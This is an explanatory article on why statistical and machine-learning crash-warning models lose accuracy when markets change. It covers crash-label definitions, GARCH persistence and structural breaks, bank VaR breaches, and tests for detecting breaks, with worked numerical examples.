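# Why statistical and machine-learning models of price crashes fail when markets change

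## What a crash model is asked to do, and what it means for a market to change

A stock-market crash is a large, fast fall in prices across a whole market. Crash models are statistical or machine-learning procedures that use data from before such a fall, such as past prices, option prices or credit figures, to produce a warning, usually a score or probability for a crash within a fixed number of days. Investors want these warnings so they can sell in time, and central banks want them so they can prepare. Many of these models describe past crashes well but predict later ones much less well. *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets* (Gelos, 2025) reports on research at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It says that traditional econometric models have a very limited ability to predict market anomalies outside the data used to build them. This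 is partly because market stress is rare, so there are few examples to learn from.

A model can fit every crash in its record and still miss the next one. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) describes a detector that counts loops in the geometric shape of market data, with an alarm threshold set on data from 2003 to 2006. In a four-year test period, it gave an alarm in all ten time windows that contained stress. On the Covid shock of 2020, it almost always ranked calm windows as more stressed than those that contained stress. The paper interprets these results to mean that the loop count detects the correlated build-up of stress typical of the global financial crisis and is not a universal warning.

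### One price series, two crash labels

A return is the change in a price divided by the price before the change. On 19 November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell from 7,323.63 to 7,175.83, a return of −2.0%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period. The returns on 18, 19 and 20 November were −0.2%, −2.0% and −3.7%, so volatility over those three days was about 1.7 percentage points.

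To train or test a model, its builder also needs a crash label, a rule that marks a date as followed by a crash. An end-point rule marks a date if the index closes at least 5% lower exactly five trading days later. A lowest-point rule looks almost the same, but it marks a date if the index closes at least 5% lower on any of the next five trading days. The table applies both rules to the same fall, using closing levels from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026), ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

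| Date in November 2026 | S&P 500 close | Change after five trading days | Change to the lowest close in those days | End-point rule | Lowest-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7,592.40 | −5.5% | −5.5% | crash | crash |
| 13 | 7,561.67 | −8.6% | −8.6% | crash | crash |
| 17 | 7,340.53 | −1.9% | −5.9% | no crash | crash |
| 18 | 7,323.63 | −1.9% | −5.6% | no crash | crash |

The index bottomed on 20 November and then rebounded, so an alarm on the 17th or 18th counts as a success under one rule and a false alarm under the other. A third common test is the "correction", a fall of 10% from a recent peak. The index was 8.2% below its October record on 19 November and about 11.6% below it a day later, when *Wall Street suffers historic losses* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that it had entered correction territory. The fall was too small to meet a 20% threshold.

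Researchers have not agreed on a definition either, as *Origin of Crashes in 3 US stock markets* points out. *ORCA* (2026), which presents a machine-learning system for the S&P 500, uses a lowest-point rule for crashes (a fall of more than 7% within ten trading days) but an end-point rule for rallies. *Predicting critical crashes?* tests a bubble model against unbroken runs of losses totaling more than 15%, which would exclude the losing streak of November 2026. The Dow Jones index had four such runs between 1912 and 2000, in 1929, 1932, 1933 and 1987.

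Other labels adjust for how turbulent the market already is. *Detecting Changes in Asset Co-Movement Using the Autoencoder Reconstruction Ratio* (2020) subtracts a moving average of returns from the day's return, divides by a moving standard deviation, and marks a crash when the result is below −1.5. If the average is zero, a fall of more than 0.9% counts as a crash when the standard deviation is 0.6%, but the fall must exceed 3% when the standard deviation is 2%. This label marks somewhat under a tenth of days as crashes, many of which would not ordinarily be called that.

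The choice of definition affects how good a model looks. In a study of China's 2015 crash, *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) counts a day as a crash when more than 800 stocks fall to their daily limit of 10%. In its experiments, thresholds below 600 or 700 gave no early signal because they included too many noisy days, and accuracy fell above 800 because too few crashes remained. So the study chose its definition partly by how well its own method could detect crashes. The breadth of the definition also matters in other research. In a survey of the literature, Gelos notes that machine learning has a poor record on banking crises but more positive results on financial crises defined more broadly.

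### Clustering, regimes and breaks

Whatever the label, a fitted model is useful only if the market keeps behaving as it did in the data. Formally, this condition is called stationarity. A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time, which means the joint distribution of returns over any run of days is the same as over an equally long run ten or fifty years later. Individual months can still differ widely, so a volatile month is not by itself evidence that the market has changed.

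*The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (Mandelbrot, 1963) observed that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes", in either direction, and that small changes tend to follow small ones. Mandelbrot credited the economist Hendrik Houthakker with stressing the point for daily cotton prices, and in a later interview for Web of Stories he compared a chart of price changes to a snake of very variable width. The pattern is now called volatility clustering. In November 2026, the S&P 500's moves stayed large while their direction reversed. The index fell 3.7% in one day (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026) and swung for days afterward. On the 25th it was down 3.2% at one point but closed only 0.3% lower. Yet *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reported the strongest week in more than a year.

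Large price changes can cluster without any change in the underlying process. Mandelbrot sketched a process with fixed transition rules in which prices fluctuate little until a large change occurs, then oscillate on that larger scale for some time. GARCH, the standard volatility model, also produces clusters with fixed coefficients.

A regime is a state of the market, such as calm or stress, with its own statistical behaviour, and it may recur. Suppose a calm day is followed by another calm day 98% of the time, and a stressed day by another stressed day 95% of the time. Calm spells then last 50 days on average and stressed spells 20, and over a long record the market spends about 29% of its days under stress. Ang and Timmermann (2011), in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, show that switching between regimes with different volatilities makes squared returns correlate from one day to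 the next. The effect gets stronger as the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same regime, minus one, increases. Here that value is 0.93. Recurring regimes therefore also produce volatility clustering. If the switching probabilities stay fixed, the whole process can still be stationary, even though returns behave differently in each regime.

A structural break is a lasting change after which the old parameters no longer hold. Ang and Timmermann describe models of such breaks in which the process never returns to an earlier regime. They think these models suit technological change and political or legal changes that are unlikely to repeat. Mandelbrot's cotton data seem to contain an early example. When he compared daily price changes from around 1950 with monthly changes from 1880 to 1940, the ratios were absurdly large. He suspected that price support had made cotton prices less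 variable by 1950, and when he replaced the 1950 data with daily changes from around 1900, the ratios became reasonable.

A break is the hardest of these for a fitted model because a longer history stops helping. When returns merely cluster, more data sharpen the estimates, and when regimes recur, an earlier stressed period is a guide to the next. After a break, the old data greatly outnumber the new but describe a market that no longer exists, while the new data contain few or no crashes. The *ORCA* label marks about 0.9% of days, or about two in a year of 250 trading days, and those two may well belong to the same fall. Mandelbrot saw in his results some support for economists' feeling that prediction is feasible only when the sample is very large and stationary, or small with values of comparable size. A market that crashes soon after a break meets neither of these conditions.

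Telling the cases apart while they happen is hard, since all of them can begin with the same run of large moves. Ross (2012) points out in *Modeling Financial Volatility in the Presence of Abrupt Changes* that GARCH treats volatility as drifting, although research suggests that it often jumps as well. From 1979 to 1982, while the Federal Reserve was targeting the money supply, US interest rates behaved differently. Ang and Timmermann list this period among their regimes, but an analyst in 1980 had no way to know that it would end.

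### How to score a warning

In-sample fit is how well a model matches the data used to build it, and it is easy to achieve. The rule "give an alarm in 1929, 1932, 1933 and 1987" identifies all four Dow crashes in those years but cannot forecast another. An out-of-sample test uses data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. One BIS project that Gelos described trained a neural network on data up to the end of 2020 to forecast disorder in currency markets 60 business days ahead. The network then clearly signalled the banking turmoil of March 2023, an out-of-sample success. It did not forecast the Covid stress even in sample because, Gelos said, there had been no signals from markets. Refitting a model cannot fix this kind of failure when the inputs contain no warning.

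A real-time estimate uses only data available on the day, while a hindsight estimate uses the whole record. This choice can change which days are labeled as crashes. *An Integrated Early Warning System for Stock Market Turbulence* (2019) calls CMAX, which compares a price with its recent maximum, the most widely used crisis indicator in research on stock-market warnings. A crisis is a day on which CMAX is more than a set number of standard deviations below its mean, and both the mean and the standard deviation depend on which days the analyst includes. The study dated Chinese crises using its full sample and again using only its test set. For one method, the two sets of labels differed on 16 of 729 days (2.19%).

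The loop-counting detector from the beginning of this section serves for the remaining scores. Its test period had 64 windows, ten of them with stress:

- The base rate, or how often the event occurs before any warning is considered, was 10 in 64, about 16%.
- The hit rate, the share of events that an alarm preceded or, for a detector of current stress, accompanied, was 10 in 10.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of windows without stress in which the detector nevertheless gave an alarm, was about 48%. Only 27.8% of its alarms were right, which implies some 36 alarms, 26 of them in the 54 calm windows.

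A model can therefore catch every crash and still give poor warnings. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) reports a starker case, a neural network that caught 100% of the crash cases around the dot-com bust. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and its overall accuracy were both 61.3%. Since it missed no crashes but gave some false alarms, the two figures can be equal only if it gave an alarm every time.

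The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem because it measures ranking. It is the chance that a model ranks a random pre-crash case above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten stressed and 54 calm windows make 540 pairs, and the loop count's AUC of 0.818 means it ranked about 442 of them correctly. Only 0.06% of 20,000 random shuffles of the labels did as well, so the ranking within that period is unlikely to be luck. On the Covid episode the AUC was 0.009. The dot-com network had an AUC of 0.412, despite its hits.

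*Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) prefers the AUC for rare events because it needs no alarm threshold, and a well-calibrated model would almost never give such events a probability above one half. But a good AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would face. A model's AUC can also change when the market changes. In *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026), a machine-learning classifier for crashes in individual US stocks had an AUC of 0.706 in the quiet years 2015–2019, 0.561 in 2020–2022 and 0.665 from 2023 to April 2026.

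### Five kinds of model and three tasks

Work on crash warnings mainly uses five kinds of model. Volatility models use recent returns to forecast the size of coming price moves. Regressions use coefficients estimated from past data to turn predictors such as share valuations or interest rates into an expected return or a crash probability. Regime-switching models estimate the probability that the market is currently in a stressed rather than a calm state. Bubble detectors look for price growth that cannot last, and some also estimate a likely date for its end. Machine-learning classifiers combine many inputs into a score used to classify a date as pre-crash or not.

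People use all five to "predict crashes", but the phrase covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. One is to forecast how turbulent a market will be, whichever way prices go. Clustering makes this feasible, and there is good evidence that it works. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026) forecasts stress in the US stock market one month ahead, using only information available at the time. Over 2005–2024 it reached an AUC of 0.800, against 0.752 for its benchmark. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the full distribution of future conditions in currency, money and Treasury markets. Its errors in estimating the percentiles of that distribution are up to 27% lower than those of models that use only an indicator's own past, and the gains are largest three to twelve months ahead.

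Judging a market's vulnerability means estimating how much damage a shock would do if one came. According to the BIS summary of *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, ordinary stress indices often fail to separate such vulnerabilities from general market sentiment, which makes them weaker predictors. In 2026 an obvious candidate for such a vulnerability was the market's weight in AI stocks, which, according to the Associated Press, had produced Wall Street's big gains that year and then its slide. That weight was also present during the gains, and it didn't indicate when a slide would begin.

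Timing a crash means identifying the days before it starts. A model can score well on a crash label without doing this, because many of the labelled days fall when the market is already turbulent. *ORCA* reports an AUC of 0.711 on its crash label with 206 inputs, while a plain volatility model with four inputs reached 0.763. This suggests that much of a crash score comes from recognizing existing turbulence. Timing is difficult even when an alarm counts as correct up to a year before a crash. In the Dow study, only 229 of 4,761 test dates fell within that window, so random alarms would have been right 4.8% of the time. An alarm on the evening of 20 November 2026 for a further crash in the coming week would have been wrong, even though a forecast of large moves that week would have been right.

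## Volatility models: why they see turbulence but not its start

GARCH, the standard volatility model, is short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. The name means roughly that variance, the square of volatility, changes over time and depends on its own past. The economist Robert Engle published the first version, ARCH, in 1982 and applied it to British inflation. Tim Bollerslev generalized it in 1986. The common form, GARCH(1,1), has one equation:

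variance tomorrow = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × (today's variance)

Today's variance is the model's forecast for today, made the evening before. The constant ω (omega) keeps the forecast from sinking to zero in a long calm. The coefficient α (alpha) sets how far the newest return moves the forecast, and β (beta) sets how much of the old forecast carries over. Engle's version had only the constant and past squared returns. Bollerslev added the old forecast, which summarizes the whole history of returns in one number. Squaring a return removes its sign, so a 6% rise and a 6% fall have the same effect, although some later variants give falls more weight.

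An analyst usually fits the model by choosing the three coefficients that make the past returns most likely. The model outputs a volatility, and to turn that into the probability of a crash, the analyst must also assume a distribution for the daily shocks, often a normal one.

### A 6% fall on a calm day

Take ω = 0.01, α = 0.08 and β = 0.91, with returns in percent, and suppose today's volatility is 0.6%, so that today's variance is 0.36. The index then falls 6%. That is ten times its volatility, or a "ten-sigma" event, after the Greek letter for a standard deviation. If shocks were normal, a fall that large would come about once in 10²³ trading days. The forecast for tomorrow becomes

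0.01 + 0.08 × 36 + 0.91 × 0.36 = 3.22,

and the square root of 3.22 is 1.8%. The forecast has tripled, but only for the day after the crash. For the day of the crash itself it was 0.6%.

The new forecast is still useful. If the index falls another 5% the next day, that is a 2.8-sigma move, which is rare but no longer implausible, and the forecast for the third day rises to 2.2%. A trader who cut positions after the first fall would avoid part of the second loss.

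How long the volatility forecast stays high after a crash depends on α + β, which econometricians call persistence. The model's forecasts return to a long-run variance V. When today's variance is V, the expected squared return and tomorrow's expected variance are also V, so V = ω + (α + β)V, which gives V = ω/(1 − α − β) = 0.01/0.01 = 1. The long-run volatility is therefore 1% a day. Subtracting V from both sides of the forecast equation shows that the expected gap between variance and V shrinks by the factor α + β, here 0.99, each day. After k days 0.99ᵏ of the gap remains, so it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 trading days, a little over three months. The crash left variance 2.22 above its long-run level. Sixty-nine days later the expected excess is 1.11, and expected volatility is still about 1.45% a day.

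By the same arithmetic, a forecast that starts from a variance of 0.36 in a calm market climbs slowly towards the average of 1 but doesn't pass it at any horizon. A GARCH model therefore cannot forecast above-average turbulence while the market is calm, however well an analyst has fitted it. The forecast can rise above the average only after a large return, when the turbulence has already begun.

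### How a structural break passes for persistence

Fitted GARCH models often have a persistence very close to one, which implies that shocks to volatility last for months or years. Structural breaks may partly explain this by making persistence look higher than it is.

Suppose volatility is 0.5% for 1,000 days and 1.5% for the next 1,000, and that within each period returns are independent draws from a normal distribution. Volatility doesn't cluster within either period, so a large return on Monday doesn't help predict Tuesday's. Over the whole record, however, the large squared returns are mostly in the second half, so squared returns are correlated. The correlation is about 0.16 for returns one day apart and about 0.15 for those 100 days apart. In a GARCH model this correlation shrinks by the factor α + β with each extra day. To match such a slow decline, α + β must be about 0.999, which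 gives shocks a half-life of about 620 days, although the true half-life within each period is zero. The matching α is only about 0.02, so the fitted model's volatility forecast barely changes after a new shock, and half of that change remains more than two years later.

Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990), in *Persistence in variance, structural change, and the GARCH model*, confirmed on daily stock returns and in simulations that measured persistence is sensitive to such shifts when the analyst ignores them. Mikosch and Stărică, in *Non-stationarities in financial time series*, showed theoretically that a changing average level of variance can by itself explain both near-one persistence and correlations in volatility that seem never to die out. A persistence of exactly one would also make the variance of returns infinite, because the formula for V then divides by zero, but studies of extreme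 returns contradict this.

If breaks are the cause, estimates should rise as the record gets longer and includes more breaks. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006) collected published estimates in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model* and found this pattern. The table gives four of these estimates for daily returns on the S&P index, with the half-lives they imply.

| Period | Days | α + β | Half-life in trading days |
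|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1956 | 750 | 0.831 | 4 |
| 1982–1991 | 2,370 | 0.974 | 26 |
| 1953–1990 | 9,558 | 0.995 | 138 |
| 1928–1991 | 17,055 | 0.997 | 231 |

The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different studies with somewhat different models. But Krämer and Tameze Azamo also point out that calendar time matters more than the number of observations. Estimated persistence was only 0.4 to 0.7 with about 3,000 hourly returns, but more than 0.9 with about 500 monthly returns, which span some four decades and so leave more time for a break to occur.

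Mikosch and Stărică (2004), in *Changes of Structure in Financial Time Series and the GARCH Model*, tested the idea on the S&P 500. They fitted a GARCH model to the 1953–1956 data in the table's top row, then checked in moving windows of 125 days whether it still described the index. It did for about ten years, but then failed repeatedly. In most of the pronounced failures, the market was more variable than the model implied, and most of the recessions in the period coincided with such a failure. The longest failure began in 1973, around the oil crisis, and lasted almost four years. When they refitted the model every two months on the previous two years of data, the long-run variance it implied rose and fell in much the same pattern, which a single V for 1953–1990 would have averaged out.

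*Do Cryptocurrency Markets Differentiate Infrastructure from Regulatory Shocks?* (2026) found the same pattern in cryptocurrencies. Average persistence across its assets was 0.988 when the model was fitted to each asset's full record, and 0.910 when the records were split at detected breaks. The implied half-life of a volatility shock falls from 57 days to 7. The paper treats this result as descriptive only, because the segments are short and the break dates were chosen by searching the same data.

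High persistence is not always spurious, however. *Modelling Returns and Volatilities During Financial Crises* (2014) let the coefficients change at breaks and found that persistence in Japan's Nikkei index rose from 0.90 to about 0.98 during the asset-price bubble of 1986–1991. Shocks may last longer in some periods than in others. An analyst who estimates persistence of 0.99 over a long record can't tell from that number alone whether volatility fades slowly or its average level has changed.

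### Do fat tails or changing coefficients repair the model?

Defenders of GARCH reply that these are faults of the simplest version. One repair replaces the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one, in which extreme shocks are more common. This removes the absurd probability in the worked example. Mikosch and Stărică's model for 1953–1956 used a Student t distribution with 5.24 degrees of freedom, which gives a ten-sigma fall a probability of about 1 in 50,000 per day, or once in roughly 200 years of trading. But the probability is the same on every day with the same forecast volatility, so the model still doesn't distinguish the calm days before a crash from other calm days.

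Fat-tailed distributions can also weaken a volatility model's response to a crash. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared normal and fat-tailed GARCH models on the daily trading results of five large US banks. During the financial crisis, the fat-tailed versions did only moderately better at three banks, and the normal version did better at the two with extreme losses. A jointly fitted fat-tailed model can attribute a huge loss to the tail of the distribution instead of to higher volatility, so its forecast for the following days rises less. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a model with sudden jumps, which responded too slowly to the crisis.

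Another repair lets the coefficients change. A model with switching parameters has one set for calm and another for stress, but it must estimate which hidden regime the market is in. A simpler approach is to refit the coefficients often on recent data. In simulations, *Adaptive pointwise estimation in time-inhomogeneous conditional heteroscedasticity models* (2009) found that β in an ordinary GARCH model drifted towards one once the data contained breaks, while locally fitted estimates became imprecise but stayed fairly close to the true value. The better coefficients did not improve forecasts much. A cruder ARCH model, fitted only to recent data, forecast almost as well as both GARCH methods and beat them shortly after all but one of the breaks.

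Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, applied GARCH to a portfolio split equally between US stocks, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. With coefficients fixed in 2019, losses exceeded a limit based on the forecast on nine days in the first quarter of 2020, which included the March crash. Refitting the coefficients daily reduced this to six days, a third fewer, though the test covered only one portfolio and one quarter.

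Abboud and colleagues' coefficients also show how quickly a crash can distort a fit. They estimated α at 0.286 and β at 0.587 on 6 March, and at 0.394 and 0.602 on 28 March, each time using the previous 261 days of data. They read the higher α as a sign that the structure of the market had changed, but the evidence for that is thin because the rise of 0.108 is about the size of the later estimate's standard error, 0.105. The sum of the two coefficients rose more, from 0.873 to 0.996, so three weeks of new data lengthened the implied half-life of a shock from 5 days to 173.

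### What the delay costs a bank

Banks convert volatility forecasts into value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed on a set share of days, commonly 1%. If shocks are normally distributed, a 1% VaR is 2.33 times the forecast volatility. In the worked example, it is 1.4% of the portfolio on the evening before the crash and 4.2% on the evening after. The 6% loss in the crash is more than four times the VaR from the evening before. In early 2020, losses at leading US dealers were also more than four times their VaR on some days, according to *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*.

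A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is called a breach, or "exception". A bank with an accurate 1% VaR should have two or three a year, as *Exceptions to the rule* explains, which is about 0.6 a quarter. Many banks calculate VaR with historical simulation instead of GARCH. This method applies the market moves of the past one to five years to today's positions and takes the loss that only the worst 1% of results exceed. It responds to turbulence even more slowly than GARCH, because a few turbulent days hardly change a sample of several hundred.

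Before June 2007, losses at the five US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied almost never exceeded VaR, which was roughly twice as large as the banks' results warranted. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. A rate of 10% is 25 breaches a year. The breaches came in clusters because VaR took months to rise while volatility rose within days.

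The next table compares single quarters. The 2007 figures come from FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, the 2020 figures from Abboud and colleagues and *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*, and the 2025 figures from Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

| Quarter | Bank | Breaches (about 0.6 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2007 | UBS | 16 |
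| July–September 2007 | Credit Suisse | 7 |
| January–March 2020 | Nine systemic US banks, average | 6.3 |
| January–March 2020 | BNP Paribas | 9 |
| April–June 2025 | Goldman Sachs | 2 |
| April–June 2025 | JPMorgan | 2 |
| April–June 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 1 |

UBS had not had a VaR breach since 1998, but that nine-year record did not predict the quarter that followed. The tariff shock of April 2025 caused far fewer breaches, though the US total was still the highest since 2021. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reported that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two breaches each in that month alone.

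Breaches raise a bank's capital requirement because US rules multiply its VaR by a factor that rises from 3 to 4 with the number of breaches in the past 250 days. JPMorgan's factor rose to 3.5 in 2025. The breaches of March 2020 would have added $3.3 billion to capital requirements across the banks, but regulators disregarded those between 6 and 27 March. Abboud and colleagues use their benchmark to support that decision. They blame extraordinary markets more than deficient models, because the best GARCH model had six breaches on a simple portfolio and the banks averaged 6.3 on far more complicated ones. The comparison is evidence that the banks' models weren't unusually bad, but the best available alternative still had about ten times as many breaches as it should have had.

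Within a crisis, GARCH has a better record. In 2007–2008, losses at the five banks still breached its forecasts too often, but less often than they breached those of the banks' own models, and the breaches did not cluster. In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran also found that simple GARCH-type models easily outperformed the internal VaRs of seven international banks. But O'Brien and Szerszen found that after a very large one-day loss, the GARCH forecast tended to exceed the volatility that followed, as one would expect from a model that squares the latest return.

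Banks could also have used more of the information they had. Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that two things helped to forecast further breaches: breaches in the previous ten business days and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices. An accurate VaR would already have taken both into account. This fits other evidence that turbulence is forecastable once it has started, including a 2026 study in which option-implied signals forecast volatility far better than they forecast returns.

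### When calm is the warning

A low volatility forecast is usually a good sign for tomorrow, but over several years, calm may be a warning sign. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) combines stock-market data for 60 countries, covering up to 211 years, with the dates of 259 banking crises. It measures each year's volatility from 12 monthly returns and compares it with a slowly moving trend estimated only from past data. The paper uses this measure instead of GARCH partly because volatility in a GARCH model returns to a single long-run level, whereas the long historical records seemed to contain several.

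After controlling for factors such as inflation and public debt, the level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but long spells of volatility below trend did. After five years below trend, each 1% that volatility was below its trend raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. The effect was weaker after one year of calm (0.64%). It was also weaker after ten years (0.84%), perhaps because people stop regarding a very long calm as unusual.

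Danielsson and colleagues explain the link with the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that stability is destabilizing. People who see little risk borrow and lend more, and the loans get worse. In the researchers' data, low volatility preceded both credit booms and higher leverage (assets relative to equity) at financial institutions. VaR limits are one way low volatility leads to more risk-taking. If a trading desk must keep its VaR below a fixed sum, a drop in measured volatility from 1% to 0.6% lets it hold positions two-thirds larger. The desk must then cut those positions when volatility jumps, possibly at the same time as every other desk with a similar model.

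Low volatility alone reached an AUC of 0.76 as a warning signal. On the smaller sample from an earlier study of credit growth, it reached 0.80, or 0.85 when combined with credit growth. These scores are in-sample, but low volatility kept some predictive power out of sample, when Danielsson and colleagues forecast each year from 1981 to 2010 using only earlier data.

The signal is weak, though. In the five years before 48 distinct crises, volatility averaged only about 0.5% below trend, while it typically deviated from trend by about 3% in either direction. Many calm spells of that size must have ended without a crisis. The link also depends on the period. It was absent before the First World War, when stock markets mattered less to the economy. It was also absent in a sample of 24 developed countries from 1967 to 2006, under either of two lists of crises, but was present in the full historical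 record for the same countries.

These results concern banking crises, which need not coincide with a crash in share prices. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also looked at stock-market crises and found that unusually high and unusually low volatility both made them more likely.

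## Structural breaks: when the fitted relationship stops holding

Volatility models forecast the size of price moves but not their direction. To forecast direction as well, analysts often use a regression that links next month's return to something they know today:

return next month = a + b × (warning variable today) + error

The warning variable is often a valuation ratio such as the dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends divided by the share price. A low yield suggests that shares are expensive and will earn less, so b should be positive. The analyst chooses a and b to minimize the squared errors over the past record. Every later forecast relies on those two numbers staying the same.

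Suppose the fit gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.3, with returns and yields in percent. The forecast for next month is 0.7% when the yield is 4%, and −0.05% when it is 1.5%. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the probability of losing more than 10% in the month is 0.37% at the higher yield and 0.64% at the lower one. So even while the relationship holds, the regression gives only a weak crash warning.

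Now suppose b drops to zero, perhaps because companies start buying back shares instead of paying dividends, and the expected return becomes 0.5% a month at any yield. With the old coefficients, the forecast at a yield of 1.5% is still −0.05%, which is too low by 0.55 percentage points every month. An investor who stays out of the market because of this forecast gives up an expected 6% a year. Refitting corrects the error slowly. With 20 years of old data and two years of new data, the estimate of b falls only from 0.30 to about 0.27, if the yield varies similarly in both periods.

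### How analysts find a break, and why they find it late

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for a break whose date the analyst knows beforehand, such as a change in tax law. The analyst fits one regression to the whole record, then one to the data before the date and another to the data after it. Two regressions always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

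F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here S is the sum of squared errors from the single regression, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate ones, k is the number of coefficients in each regression, and n is the number of months. A large F suggests that the coefficients changed.

An analyst who doesn't know the break date can calculate F for each candidate date and take the largest value. But the largest of many values will often be high even in a stable record, so the threshold has to be higher. For one coefficient at the 5% level, it rises from about 3.8 to about 8.7 if the search covers the middle 70% of the record. Such a search also doesn't test for breaks in the most recent 15% of the record, which is the last three years of a 20-year record.

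Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method finds several breaks at unknown dates. It divides the record into segments at the dates that leave the smallest total squared error, and accepts an extra break only if the fit improves enough. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) tested the method on simulated data with known breaks. In samples of 200 observations with a large break after the 100th, the average estimated break date was 98 or 99. In samples of 100 with a large break after the 75th, it was only 62. Some of that gap probably comes from runs in which the method found no break, which seem to count as date zero. Either way, the method did worst when the break was recent, which is when a forecaster most needs it. It also failed to detect breaks that changed only the size of the errors.

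For live monitoring, analysts can use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which keeps a running total of forecast errors, each divided by its standard deviation. If the coefficients are stable, the total fluctuates around zero. After a break, it tends to drift away from zero, and the test raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary must be wider than for a single test because checking every month creates many chances for a false alarm.

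Stock returns are so noisy that detecting a change can take decades. Suppose the mean monthly return falls by 0.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. Each scaled error is then off by 0.125 on average, so after n months the total has drifted by 0.125n, while its random variation has a standard deviation of √n. The drift reaches two standard deviations when 0.125√n = 2, or after 256 months, more than 21 years. If the mean monthly return shifted by 2 points instead, it would take 16 months.

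*Predicting Factor Decay* (Lee, 2026) gives a real example of the delay, using two stock factors. The value factor is the return on cheap stocks minus the return on expensive ones, and the size factor is the return on small companies' stocks minus the return on large companies' stocks. On calm days before 2008, the previous day's value return explained an extra 2.06% of the variation in the size return, with a coefficient of −0.189. On calm days after 2008, it explained less than 0.01%, and the coefficient was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

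A search over all dates placed the main break in June 1998. The test gave very strong evidence that the relationship had changed (p ≈ 10⁻¹³), but the 90% confidence interval for the date ran from 1993 to 2014. Lee then repeated the search using only the data available at each year-end from 2000 to 2020. The search first detected the break at the end of 2004, six years after its estimated date, and that estimate stayed the same in every later search. The link may instead have faded gradually, with no single break date. In five-year windows, the test statistic for the link halved about every 3.4 years.

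The evidence covers only one pair of factors, which Lee chose after screening 30, and the link was too weak to trade on profitably. Lee also sorted days into calm and turbulent using a model fitted to the whole record, although the break also appeared when Lee used the VIX to define calm days. A test on 2013–2024 showed no link on calm days, which could mean that the link had died or that it had never been real. The best evidence that it was once real is that Lee found it again in 1996–2007 using a model trained only on 1990–1995 data. However, the link in that later period was clearer on turbulent days than on calm ones, and the choice of three regimes relied on data from after the training period.

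### When outdated data still help

Pesaran and Timmermann show that discarding the data from before a break can make forecasts worse, even when the analyst knows that the break has occurred. The older data bias the estimate towards a relationship that no longer holds, but an estimate from only a short record after the break is very imprecise.

The simplest case is a forecast of the mean return with no warning variable. Let the monthly noise be σ = 4 points and the shift in the mean δ = 0.5 points, with m = 240 months of data before the break and n months after it. An average over all the data gives the old months a weight of m/(m + n). The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance:

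all data: [δ × m/(m + n)]² + σ²/(m + n)

new data only: σ²/n

With 24 months of new data, pooling all the data gives an error of 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.27, while using only the new data gives 16/24 = 0.67. The two errors are equal when n = σ²m/(δ²m − σ²) = 3,840/44, or 87.3 months. Discarding the old data reduces the error only from the 88th month, more than seven years after the break.

The analyst can also keep only the most recent old data. The last two columns of the table show the smallest error this can achieve and how many months of old data it requires.

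| Months since the break | All data | New data only | Best window | Old months in best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 240 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 69 |
| 88 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 50 |
| 120 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 44 |

Even ten years after the break, the best estimate uses 44 months of data from before it. But the value of old data depends heavily on the size of the shift. If the mean shifts by a full point, then from the 18th month after the break onward, using only new data is better than pooling all the data, whereas pooling is always better if the shift is a quarter of a point.

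Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regressions. Data from before the break are more useful when the shift is small, when there are few data from after it, and when returns are noisier after the break than before. A market that has just become turbulent meets the last two conditions. The proofs assume that no further break comes in the month of the forecast, and that the warning variable is independent of the regression's errors at all dates. A valuation ratio violates the second assumption, because an unexpected fall in prices changes the ratio.

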